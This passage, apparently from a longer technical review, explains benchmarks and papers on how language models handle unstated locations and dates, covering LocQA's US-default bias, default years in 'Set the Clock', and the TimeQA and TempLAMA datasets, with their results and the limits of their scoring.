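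| Replaces the local answer with the US one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the US constitution |
| Uses the US or English as a point of comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model compares Spanish with English |

The largest group of replies that gave a US answer also gave the correct local answer. Most of the remaining US answers matched the local answer by coincidence, as with the Indonesian drinking age. Only 6.5% of replies replaced the local answer with the US one.

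The Korean reply in the table also began by explaining that the code depends on the user's location. A Korean speaker in either Seoul or Los Angeles can find the right code in it. The paper still calls the American code a gratuitous addition, and the formula gives this reply the same weight as the French one about the wrong constitution. The mean bias of 0.24 therefore combines clear errors with replies that many users would find helpful.

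### Larger and smaller countries that share a language

A second measure compares countries that share a language. It divides a country's share of the matching answers by the share expected from the data, so a score above 1 means the models favour that country. In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

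More populous countries tended to score higher. A tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a score about 0.19 higher. This relationship explains 41% of the variation between countries. The amount of web text about each country is an obvious candidate for explaining some of the rest, but the analysis considered only population.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it further to follow requests. The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of several open models, giving both three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?", to show the expected format. The tuned versions were more biased toward the US, but they usually treated countries that share a language more evenly.

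The rise in US bias and the fall in regional bias in tuned models may both come from longer lists of answers. Tuned models gave more valid answers per question, and this increase correlated at 0.95 with the rise in US bias. Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was 0.47, which was not statistically significant.

The paper calls the rise in US bias a "Cultural Alignment Tax". That may be too negative, because the formula counts every US answer in a list, so fuller replies raise the score even if a model is no more likely to assume that the user is American. But the lists aren't neutral, since a user in Seoul has no more obvious need for the American phone code than for the Chinese one.

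### When the question names the country

In another test, the researchers put the country before the question, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Models still gave some US answers, which suggests that these answers don't come only from a default used when no country is named. Among the models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, the more accurate ones tended to include the US answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64).

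The test doesn't show that better models make more errors of this kind. Suppose one model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and gives the US answer in three of them, while a better model gets 10 wrong and gives the US answer in two. The better model's share of errors with a US answer is twice as high, at 20% rather than 10%, but it makes fewer of them. The judging model was also told to record a US answer even if the reply mentioned it only for comparison. The test does suggest that missing context isn't the only cause of the lean towards the United States.

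### What should count as a fault

LocQA treats the language of a question as a clue to where the user lives. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, argue that this clue is unreliable because immigrants and international students often ask about local rules in their first language. A Chinese student in Boston who asks in Chinese about income tax probably needs the American rules, and a model that assumes China would give the wrong answer.

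Wang and Suresh gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about laws and public services, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of their English replies and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese replies. Without this instruction, they often responded to the English prompts by comparing countries or staying general.

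Wang and Suresh used people to label the replies because a judging model may itself have the assumptions under study. One person labelled all 2,520 replies, and a second labelled a sample of 150. LocQA's judging model agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 80 judgements. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. An error rate of 8% is unlikely to explain the difference between 50% and 26%, but it is larger than the 6.5% of replies said to replace the local answer, so that figure is less certain. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge gave almost the same pattern of US bias across models (correlation 0.99), although two judging models may make the same mistakes.

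A default can also be reasonable, for instance if most people who use a service in English live in the United States. The harm from a wrong guess depends on the question. A wrong emergency number is dangerous, while a wrong answer about the shape of a stop sign hardly matters.

A default does more damage when the user can't see it. Someone in Madrid who reads "The number is 911" can't tell that the answer assumes the United States, which "In the United States, the number is 911" would make clear. Wang and Suresh recommend that models either ask for the country or say which country the answer applies to. For many simple questions, saying which country seems more practical, since it takes only a few words and models rarely ask for missing context.

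In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) apply a standard closer to this one. They don't count a US answer as a fault if the reply says it applies to the United States or tells the user to check local rules. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English questions from real chatbot conversations and found faults in about 9% of replies. This is much lower than LocQA's 50%, but the two can't be compared directly because many of the real questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere.

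The overall fault rate was higher with web search (13.1%) than without it (9.1%), and only Gemini improved significantly. A search for an English question that names no country may well return American pages, though Ceron and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### The year a model assumes

Undated questions reveal a default year in the same way. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 undated questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, and a manual check of 200 found that 92.5% of those were correct. The researchers used word-level F1 to compare each model answer with the reference answer for every year and find the year it matched best.

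Meta's LLaMA 2 had training data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched those that were correct in 2019. Researchers suggest that less text had been written about the most recent facts, so the model may have seen the 2022 answer to a question far less often than earlier answers.

They tried three ways of moving the model to a later year. One was a prompt with the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five example questions with answers for that year. Another was fine-tuning on questions and answers for the target year, without mentioning the year. In adaptive fine-tuning, the training answer for each question came from the latest year for which the model seemed to know the answer, and the model learned to name that year before answering. These are the F1 scores of the largest version, LLaMA 2 70B, on new questions:

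| Method | Against 2021 answers | Against 2022 answers | Against the best-matching year for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning for 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning for 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning for 2022 raised the score against that year's answers by 62%, and the prompt raised it by almost as much. The scores in the last column hardly changed, which suggests that the model had already learned many of the newer answers but had been giving older ones. Those scores are also inflated, because a wrong answer has many chances to share a word with one of the references.

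The model's default year could also move backwards. Fine-tuning for 2010 raised its score against 2010 answers to 2.8 times the original, and fine-tuning on Natural Questions moved it towards 2017, around when that dataset was collected. Training on a fixed set of questions can thus unintentionally give a model an old default. Training the model on answers from randomly chosen years didn't move it towards recent ones, so learning the question format can't explain the gains.

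Later work has looked for the assumed year inside models. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) shifted LLaMA 2's answers to these same questions by changing its internal activity instead of fine-tuning it. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) built a newer set of about 26,000 questions covering 2010 to 2025 and found features in small models that respond to particular years.

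### Different signs of the current year

A model may not have one consistent default year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the year that models give when asked with the year implied by their verb tenses. To find the implied year, they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. For 13 base models, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

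The models' factual answers reflected an earlier date than their grammar did. van Adrichem and colleagues asked two small OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base versions gave the answer that was current when their training data ended for only 4% of prompts, and an older, once-correct answer for 81%. The instruction-tuned versions gave the current answer for 25% of prompts and declined to answer 54%. When the instruction-tuned versions named a real holder or host, it was the current one about 60% of the time.

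Telling a model the year changes only some of this behaviour. In one test, a small OLMo 2 model received a target year in its system prompt, the hidden text that comes before a user's message. The model had been fine-tuned with such prompts. When asked the year, it answered correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its choice of verbs matched only 1.7% of them. Seven of nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families also adjusted their verbs less reliably than the year they gave. A model that correctly repeats today's date may therefore still use language, and perhaps facts, from an earlier year.

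An undated question may still reach the model with a date, which further complicates measuring a default year. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, point out that the software that formats messages for many open models adds today's date to the system prompt. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes that date by default. Two researchers who run the same undated test a year apart may therefore give the model different dates without knowing it. Hidden instructions can also affect tests of place. Wang and Suresh note that companies may adapt their commercial models to a user's location in ways that outsiders can't see.

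## TimeQA: reading an article to find what was true at a given time

Every TimeQA question states the time it is about, so a model doesn't have to assume a year. Each question comes with the Wikipedia article on its subject, which averages about 1,850 tokens. The model has to find the relevant facts in the article, work out when each was true, and choose the one that fits the question.

### Three conditions for a time-sensitive question

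Chen and colleagues call a question time-sensitive if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains a time specifier, such as "in 2007" or "before 2010".
2. Changing the time specifier changes the answer.
3. Answering it takes reasoning about time.

"Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007?" meets all three conditions. Changing 2007 to 2012 changes the answer from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Miami Heat. The article gives the dates "2003–2010" for Cleveland, so a reader has to work out that 2007 falls between them. The second condition must mean only that some other date has a different answer, since the answer for 2005 is also Cleveland.

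A question about the title of "the last Harry Potter novel in 2007" fails the second condition, because there is only one last Harry Potter novel, so the year adds nothing. Many SQuAD questions that mention a time fail the third, because they repeat a time phrase from the passage and a system can find the answer by matching words.

A time-sensitive question states its context, so it is not ambiguous. TimeQA therefore tests whether a model can use a date it is given, not whether it notices that a date is missing or asks for one.

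Some of the questions may still have several correct answers. In 7% of the intervals in the data, more than one answer was true at once, as when a person has two employers. A question with "after" can also have more than one answer. For example, after 2010 LeBron James played for Miami, for Cleveland again and for Los Angeles.

### From dated facts to questions

Chen and colleagues collected about 150,000 Wikidata timelines like the one shown earlier for LeBron James. They left out numerical facts, such as a county's population, because articles rarely mention them. A program then searched the subject's Wikipedia article for each answer in the timeline. It accepted a link to the answer's own page, an exact match of the name, or similar enough wording. If it found none of these, it marked the interval "unanswerable".

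The researchers dropped timelines in which more than half of the intervals were unanswerable. They also reduced the number of timelines for very common relations, such as "plays for". About 5,500 timelines remained.

Amazon Mechanical Turk workers checked these timelines against the articles and could correct an answer, mark it as unanswerable, or add one that the program had missed. They revised 41.6% of the intervals, some because Wikidata was wrong and others because the article named a team or an employer without giving the dates. Wikidata and a text search alone would therefore have produced a poor answer key. After further filtering, 5,060 timelines remained, with an average of four intervals each.

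The workers could accept a date that the article only implies. If one event happened in 1987 and another two years later, the second happened in 1989. One example in the guidelines is less safe because it infers that a person who entered university in 1987 graduated in 1991.

Chen and colleagues turned the timelines into questions by writing two to five templates for each relation. A program filled in the subject and a time specifier with "in", "between", "before" or "after". This produced about 20,000 questions for each of the dataset's two versions, easy and hard.

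In the test set, 12.8% of the easy questions and 15.1% of the hard ones are unanswerable, meaning that the article doesn't support an answer, even if one exists. The correct response to these questions is to give no answer, so a system that declined every question would score the same percentages.

Workers also rewrote some of the template questions in more natural, varied language, 1,171 for training and 989 for testing. When trained only on template questions, BigBird, one of the models in the 2021 experiments, scored nearly six points lower on the rewritten questions than on the template ones. Chen and colleagues consider the drop small enough for the templates to stand in for real questions. But the rewritten questions are about the same generated facts, so the result shows that models can cope with different wording, not that people ask such questions.

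### The easy and hard versions

In the easy version, the time specifier matches the start or end of an interval. In the hard version, it falls inside the interval. For an article with the line "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)", the two kinds of question look like this:

| Version | Question | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Which team did LeBron James play for from 2003 to 2010? | Find the same dates in the article |
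| Hard | Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007? | Work out that 2007 lies between 2003 and 2010 |

The year 2007 may not appear in the article, or it may appear next to an unrelated event. A system that searches for the year therefore has a good chance of answering the easy question but little chance of answering the hard one. The same problem made SituatedQA's Sampled dates harder than its Start dates.

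The time specifier appears word for word in the article for only about two thirds of the easy development questions. FiD, the best model of 2021, answered over 64% of those questions correctly and 49% of the rest. The 49% is close to its 45.3% on the hard development questions, which suggests that much of its advantage on the easy version came from questions whose time specifier appears in the article.

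### When the article gives no end date

Articles often record when something began but not when it ended. Suppose that an article says a footballer joined team A in 2017 and signed a contract with team B in 2019, and the question is which team the player was with in 2018. A reader can answer it in four steps:

1. The player's time at team A began in 2017.
2. The article gives no date for its end.
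3. A footballer normally plays for one club at a time, so the move to team B in 2019 ended the time at team A.
4. The year 2018 falls between 2017 and 2019, so the answer is team A.

The third step depends on knowledge about football that isn't in the article. The same step would fail for company directors, who can join a second board without leaving the first, and for a footballer who joins the national team while staying at a club. Even for clubs the conclusion is only probable, because the player could have left team A in 2018 and spent some months without a team. Chen and colleagues list such missing end dates among the main causes of FiD's errors, along with date arithmetic and everyday knowledge, such as knowing that the Olympics after London 2012 took place in 2016.

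### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues tested two models designed for long texts. BigBird marks the start and end of an answer in the article. FiD splits the article into short passages, processes each one together with the question, and writes an answer based on all of them. These are some of the exact match scores on the test set, in per cent:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
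| FiD | TimeQA | 15.7 | 10.3 |
| FiD | Natural Questions | 23.3 | 16.0 |
| BigBird | TriviaQA | 33.7 | 27.7 |
| BigBird | Natural Questions, then TimeQA | 51.2 | 42.4 |
| FiD | Natural Questions, then TimeQA | 60.5 | 46.8 |
| People | | 89.0 | 87.0 |

Models trained only on ordinary questions did poorly, and so did models trained only on TimeQA. Training on both raised FiD's score to 60.5% on the easy version and 46.8% on the hard one. People's scores fell by only two points between the versions, compared with 13.7 for FiD, which suggests that people can easily place a year within an interval.

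Long articles were a separate difficulty. BigBird can read at most 4,096 tokens, and its accuracy fell rapidly on articles of more than 5,000 tokens, while FiD's stayed fairly even. FiD was also better at recognising unanswerable questions, by 14 points on the easy version and 18 on the hard one. Part of FiD's lead over BigBird therefore had little to do with working out whether a date falls within an interval.

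Scores also varied by relation. The models did much better on "director of" than on "position held", though the first had about 30 training examples and the second had more than 500. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the articles, which state the dates of a directorship more often than the dates of a position held.

When BigBird searched all of Wikipedia instead of receiving the right article, it answered only about 14% of the rewritten easy questions and 11% of the hard ones. The top search result was correct less than 30% of the time. Supplying one article also avoids conflicts between the dates attached to different documents. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) found that such conflicts can change a model's answer.

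### Changing the date within the same interval

A model may answer correctly because it worked out that James was at Cleveland from 2003 to 2010, or because it chose the team that the article mentions most often. To distinguish these, Chen and colleagues took correctly answered questions and randomly changed the time specifier three times, always staying within the interval in which the answer was true. Only 66% of the predictions remained correct.

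This test shows more directly than accuracy whether a model tracks time, because only the date in the question changes. A model that has worked out the interval should be able to answer for any year inside it. If a model answers "Cleveland Cavaliers" for 2007 and something else for 2005, its first answer probably came from a coincidence of wording or a lucky guess.

The paper does not specify whether a prediction had to remain correct after all three changes to count towards the 66%. If it did, and the changes were independent, the model would have been right after about 87% of individual changes (0.87³ ≈ 0.66), failing on about one in eight rather than one in three.

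The test also has a blind spot, because a model that ignores the date passes it perfectly. A change to a date outside the interval would expose it:

| Model | From 2007 to 2005 | From 2007 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the interval | Keeps Cleveland (correct) | Changes to Miami (correct) |
| Ignores the date | Keeps Cleveland (correct) | Keeps Cleveland (wrong) |
| Looks for the year in the text | May change (wrong) | May change to the wrong team |

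TimeQA's accuracy scores partly cover the second column. Each timeline has about four intervals and about four questions, so a model that gave the same answer to every question on a timeline would be right about a quarter of the time. FiD scored 46.8% on the hard version, well above that, so it must have used the dates to some extent.

Another approach is to ask the model for the dates. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) introduced TDBench, which scores the start and end dates a model gives to support its answer, as well as the answer itself. If a question requires both dates and the model gets one right, it receives 50% for the dates. A model that names the right team but gives the wrong dates would lose credit, though the dates a model states may not be what led it to the answer.

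### Rewording the date in closed-book questions

Later researchers have tested larger models on TimeQA, often without the article, which makes it a test of recall instead of reading. TempLAMA also measures recall, year by year. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked six models the hard questions without the article. Another language model judged the answers, and scores ranged from 13.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 39.3% for GPT-4.

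Wallat and colleagues also examined which changes to a time specifier break a model's answers. For most of these tests they used 3,000 questions from ArchivalQA, a dataset based on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, instead of TimeQA. For the test that reverses the question, they used 10,000 Wikidata facts. The table shows how much the scores changed relative to the original questions:

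| Change | Example | GPT-4 | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year moved to the front | "In 2019, who …?" | +2.9% | +0.6% to +4.8% |
| Year made relative | "… five years ago?" | −29.7% | −27.9% to −50.0% |
| Year removed | "Who …?" | −46.9% | −39.5% to −48.9% |
| Year shifted by ten | "… in 2009?" for 2019 | −69.2% | −43.6% to −70.4% |
| Question reversed | "When was Bush president?" | −47.4% | −47.4% to −67.7% |

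The losses with relative years are the clearest failure, because the question still refers to the same year, so the answer should stay the same. When Wallat and colleagues tested the subtraction separately, the models could do it. The researchers counted back from the year each model gave as the current one. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that models don't always answer as if it were the year they give, which may explain some of the errors.

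The losses may also look larger than they are. For relative, removed and reversed dates, the researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after the change, so questions that went from wrong to right didn't offset the losses. Any rewording probably changes some answers, so part of the decline may be unrelated to dates.

A lower score after the year is removed or shifted doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error. Without a year, the model may give a correct answer that differs from the reference. More surprisingly, each model kept more than half of its correct answers without the year. Many of these questions may not meet TimeQA's second condition because they have the same answer whatever the date. In other cases, the answer the model gives by default may happen to match the reference.

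When the year in a question is shifted, a model that tracks time should often stop giving the original answer. Wallat and colleagues describe a Mistral 7B model that named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan for 1992, which is correct, but also for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he wasn't in office. Such a model would keep its score in this test because it ignores the date. But if the question is about a single event, keeping the answer may be a sensible response to a user who has misremembered the year. The overall percentages mix the two cases. For five of the six models, the scores for one-year and ten-year shifts are identical. This may be a reporting error, so the scores are poor evidence of how the size of the shift matters.

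Reversing the question tests whether a model can use the same fact in both directions. A model that correctly names the president in 2005 should also be able to give the years of that person's presidency. In about half to two thirds of the cases where the original answer was correct, the answer to the reversed question was wrong. This is partly because the reversed question is harder, since it can require both a start and an end date.

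Moving the year to the front of the question helped every model slightly. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model reading from left to right can then look for the right period as soon as it reaches a word like "president", but they haven't tested this explanation.

A model that knew dates also couldn't necessarily compare them, as TimeQA's "before" and "after" questions require. GPT-4 gave the correct year for 77.0% of a set of Wikipedia events, but when asked which of two events ten years apart came first, it was right only 70.1% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

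A model's answer can change when a question about the same fact is reworded. Asked which team Bernardo Corradi played for in 2006, a model answered Fiorentina. Its answer changed to Inter Milan when the question used "17 years ago" and to the Italian national team when the question had no date. Asked when Corradi played for Fiorentina, it answered that he never had. Wallat and colleagues used such disagreements to predict whether Llama 3.1's original answers were correct, and did 14.9% better than always making the same guess. Inconsistency is therefore a weak but useful warning of a wrong answer, even when the right answer is unknown.

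### Newer models with the article

Two 2026 papers tested language models on TimeQA with the article supplied, and their results differ widely. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, included two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTime*, tested general models with different prompts on samples of 1,000 questions from each version. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026. The table gives exact match scores in per cent:

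| Source | Model and method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o, no article | 21.6 | 20.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | o4-mini | 44.1 | 37.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, worked step by step | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, examples in the prompt | 80.8 | 68.8 |
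| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, worked step by step | 85.3 | 75.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, AdapTime | 85.4 | 77.7 |

o4-mini scored lower on exact match than FiD did in 2021, but this doesn't necessarily show worse comprehension of the articles, because FiD had trained on thousands of TimeQA answers and could learn how the references usually word them. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words much as word-level F1 does, o4-mini scored 63.4 and 53.1, close to FiD's F1 of 67.9 and 54.6.

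The set-up must also explain much of the gap between the two papers, since Qwen3-8B is only twice the size of Qwen3-4B-Thinking but scored almost three times as high. Differences in the prompts, the expected answer format and the handling of unanswerable questions could all contribute. The scoring method matters just as much when models answer without the article, so a TimeQA score means little without the details of the test. When Wallat and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to think step by step, its score on the hard questions rose from 13.7% to 33.8% according to the judging model, but the share of replies containing the reference answer fell from 7.7% to 3.3%.

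Comparisons within each paper are safer. Working step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 4.5 points on the easy version and 6.8 on the hard one, and Qwen3-8B's by 1.9 and 6.0. The reasoning model o4-mini beat GPT-4o by 4.2 and 7.2 points, though these models also differ in other ways. So intermediate steps seem to help most when the date falls inside an interval. DeepSeek-V3 scored within four points of people on the easy questions but about 11 points below them on the hard ones.

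AdapTime lets the model choose among three further steps. The model can split the question, first listing all possible answers and then choosing the one that fits the date. It can also rewrite the article as a timeline and check its answer against supporting sentences. Most of the improvement over answering without reasoning came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Compared with that, AdapTime raised DeepSeek-V3's score by only 0.1 points on easy questions and 2.1 on hard ones.

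Giving the model less text sometimes helped as well. When GPT-4o mini picked out the sentences with relevant dates and GPT-4o read only those, GPT-4o's exact-match score rose to 45.2% on easy questions and 34.1% on hard ones. But its ROUGE-1 score on the hard questions fell from 49.4 to 46.8, so the benefit there is uncertain.

### Declining to answer

Models had particular difficulty with unanswerable questions. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, and it named Pierre Fabre. Another TimeQA question dates that marriage from 1968 to 1974, so GPT-4o had named a man she married later.

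The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) to answer questions or decline them. It scored 43.4% on the easy version and 35.8% on the hard one, above GPT-4o. It got better at declining on the easy version, but on the hard version it answered more of the questions it should have declined.

The reward may have encouraged this. Apart from a bonus for the right format, the model received 1 point for correctly declining and 2 for an exactly correct answer. If *u* is the chance that the article contains no answer and *p* is the chance that the model's answer is exactly right, the expected reward is *u* for declining and 2*p* for answering. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward only if *u* is more than twice *p*, for example above 40% when *p* is 20%. Partial credit for similar wording further favors guessing.

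Adding more unanswerable questions didn't solve the problem. When they made up half of the easy training set, instead of 12.4%, the model learned to decline every question.

The unanswerable questions also distort closed-book scores. One is about Paula Hitler's family name after April 1957. She had a family name then, but the article doesn't give it, so a model gets credit only for declining to answer. Without the article, the model has no way to detect that the answer is missing. A small Qwen2.5 model tested without the article scored 11.1% on easy questions and 13.0% on hard ones, slightly below what a system that always declined would have scored on each.

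### Knowledge and reasoning about time

Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, question whether tests of this kind measure much reasoning about time. They used nine datasets, including TimeQA, and had GPT-4o rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities. Quantitative reasoning had the single highest rating in 15 of the 8,530 training questions, and logical reasoning in only one.

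They then trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on selected questions. Knowledge of society, everyday knowledge and language comprehension improved more than quantitative or logical reasoning, even when the training questions were chosen for the reasoning they required. In another experiment, they trained the models on 428 difficult reasoning problems unrelated to time. The models got better at quantitative and logical reasoning, but their accuracy on questions about time hardly changed.

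Abbood and colleagues conclude that these datasets largely reward models for remembering how time typically works. If that holds for TimeQA, its third condition is weaker than it sounds. But the results combine very different datasets, and some of this knowledge is part of reasoning about time. For example, to infer that a footballer left one club on joining another, a reader needs to know that players normally have one club at a time, and needs almost no arithmetic.

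## TempLAMA: what a model remembers for each year

TempLAMA tests recall of dated facts, with no article to read. A model gets a year and a sentence with a gap, which it has to fill from what it learned in training. "Theresa May holds the position of ___" should end with "Home Secretary" for 2014 and "Prime Minister" for 2018. As in TimeQA, the model never has to assume a year.

### How the queries are made

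Dhingra, Cole and colleagues describe the dataset in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They took a copy of Wikidata from November 2020 and found 482,000 facts that began or ended after 2010 and whose subject and object both have Wikipedia pages. They then looked for subjects whose object had changed, and chose the nine relations with the most such subjects. For each relation they wrote one sentence and filled in the 1,000 most frequent subjects:

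| Relation | Sentence | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | (Subject) works for ___ | 9,049 |
| Sports team | (Subject) plays for ___ | 9,033 |
| Position held | (Subject) holds the position of ___ | 7,343 |
| Political party | (Subject) is a member of the ___ | 7,324 |
| Head coach | ___ is the head coach of (subject) | 4,886 |
| Chairperson | ___ is the chair of (subject) | 4,190 |
| Head of government | ___ is the head of the government of (subject) | 4,125 |
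| Owner | (Subject) is owned by ___ | 2,688 |
| Education | (Subject) attended ___ | 1,672 |

TempLAMA has one query for each year in which a fact held, for a total of 50,310 queries from 2010 to 2020. If two answers were true in the same year, both count as correct. For example, Theresa May went from home secretary to prime minister in July 2016, so either post should count for 2016.

About 20% of the queries are for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing, and all queries about one subject go into the same part. If May's queries were split between training and testing, a model could learn in training that she was home secretary in 2013 and reuse the answer for 2014. Because each subject's queries stay together, the training queries can teach a model only the expected form of the answers, such as "Liverpool F.C." instead of "Liverpool", and it has to learn the facts from ordinary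 text.

Gaps in Wikidata lead to errors in the queries. Dhingra and colleagues treat a fact with no start date as true from the beginning of the period. If Wikidata lacked the date when May became prime minister, "Prime Minister" would count as correct for 2014, and a model that mixed up her two posts would be marked correct. TimeQA's workers checked similar facts against Wikipedia articles, but the TempLAMA paper describes no such check.

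The main score is word-level F1, which can give a wrong answer partial credit.

### Averaging, forgetting and misplaced confidence

Language models usually learn from text that isn't labeled with the date it was written. Dhingra and colleagues expected this to cause three problems and built TempLAMA to look for them.

"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases", the paper that introduced TempLAMA, describes a problem it calls averaging. Some articles report that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others that he plays for the Lakers. Without dates these sentences contradict each other, and a model that learns from both may have little confidence in either team.

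Models forget facts from periods that their training text covers thinly. The web has more recent documents than old ones, partly because people update old pages. A fact that held for only a year or two in such a period may therefore appear in too few documents for a model to remember it.

A model can have misplaced confidence about the years after its training ends. Assuming that a fact won't change is often sensible, but not always. For example, a model should be confident that Alaska will have the same capital in twenty years, but unsure who will be governor, since nobody can know that yet.

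Old and new facts compete in more recent models too. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head of government or head coach. When the prompt had no date, each model preferred the earlier holder in 53% to 54% of cases. A model may do this because it never learned about the successor, so the researchers counted the cases in which a model preferred the successor when the prompt included a date but the earlier holder when it didn't. These made up 4% to 10% of the changes that a model seemed to know about. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest rate, they were only about one in eight of the cases in which it preferred the earlier holder. By this strict test, conflict between remembered facts explains a minority of outdated answers.

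### Putting the year in front of the text

Dhingra and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They collected a million news articles for each year, split them into sentences, and hid a name or a date in each sentence. They then trained Google's T5 to restore the hidden words. In one version of the training, every sentence began with the year its article appeared, as in "year: 2014".

They compared three ways of training. Here *x* is the sentence with the gap, *y* is the missing text and *t* is the year:

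| Name | Training | What the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One model on all years mixed together, with no dates | *P*(*y* given *x*) |
| Yearly | Nine separate models, one for each year from 2010 to 2018 | *P*(*y* given *x*), from the model for year *t* |
| Temporal | One model on all years, with the year in front of each sentence | *P*(*y* given *t* and *x*) |

All of them started from the same public version of T5 and trained for another 300,000 steps on text from 2010 to 2018. Their training data also included one TempLAMA training query for every 1,000 news sentences. The researchers kept 2019 and 2020 for testing, and the Yearly system used its 2018 model for those years.

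Separate models should avoid averaging, because each is trained on only one year's facts. But nine models need nine times the compute and storage of one, and none of them can learn a pattern that spans several years, such as the World Cup being held every four years. The Temporal model is an attempt to avoid averaging and still learn such patterns, with the compute and storage of a single model.

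The year prefixed to a sentence only roughly indicates when its content was true, since a news article may discuss events from decades earlier. But only about 3.9% of the news sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so the prefix gives the rest an approximate date they would otherwise lack.

### How much the year helped

These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for models with about 770 million parameters:

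| Model | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with TempLAMA training but no news | 17.8 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 15.7 |
| Uniform | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Yearly | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Temporal | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The Temporal model scored highest on TempLAMA, but it beat Uniform by only 1.5 points on the years they were trained on. Training on news made a much larger difference, raising the score from 17.8 to 28.1.

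According to the paper, the Uniform model isn't given the year, so it has to complete "Theresa May holds the position of ___" the same way for 2014 and 2018. It still came within 1.5 points of a model that is given the year, so the overall TempLAMA score is a weak measure of whether a model tracks the date.

Individual answers show the benefit more clearly. When asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, the Uniform model answered prime minister, while the Temporal model answered "Home Secretary". For the head of the British government in 2011, Uniform named May and Temporal named David Cameron. For the head of New York City's government in 2016, Uniform named Michael Bloomberg, who had left office, and Temporal named Bill de Blasio. Dhingra and colleagues chose these examples from queries that only the Temporal model got right, so they show the kind of improvement but not how common it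 was.

The prefix helped larger models more. Averaged over all years from 2010 to 2020, the TempLAMA scores were:

| Parameters | Uniform | Temporal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 20.7 | 20.5 | −0.2 |
| 770 million | 26.6 | 28.2 | +1.6 |
| 11 billion | 28.4 | 30.5 | +2.1 |

A possible reason is that a model whose input starts with the year has more to memorise, because it must store a separate answer for each period. In line with this, the Temporal model's lead on the news test shrank slightly when the researchers extended the training period back to 2004 without making the model larger.

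Performance also depended on how long a fact lasted. The Uniform model did better than the single-year models on answers that held for a long time, and worse on those that held for less than five years. Averaging would produce this pattern, since a long-lasting answer has fewer competing answers in the training text. The Temporal model's performance fell between the two.

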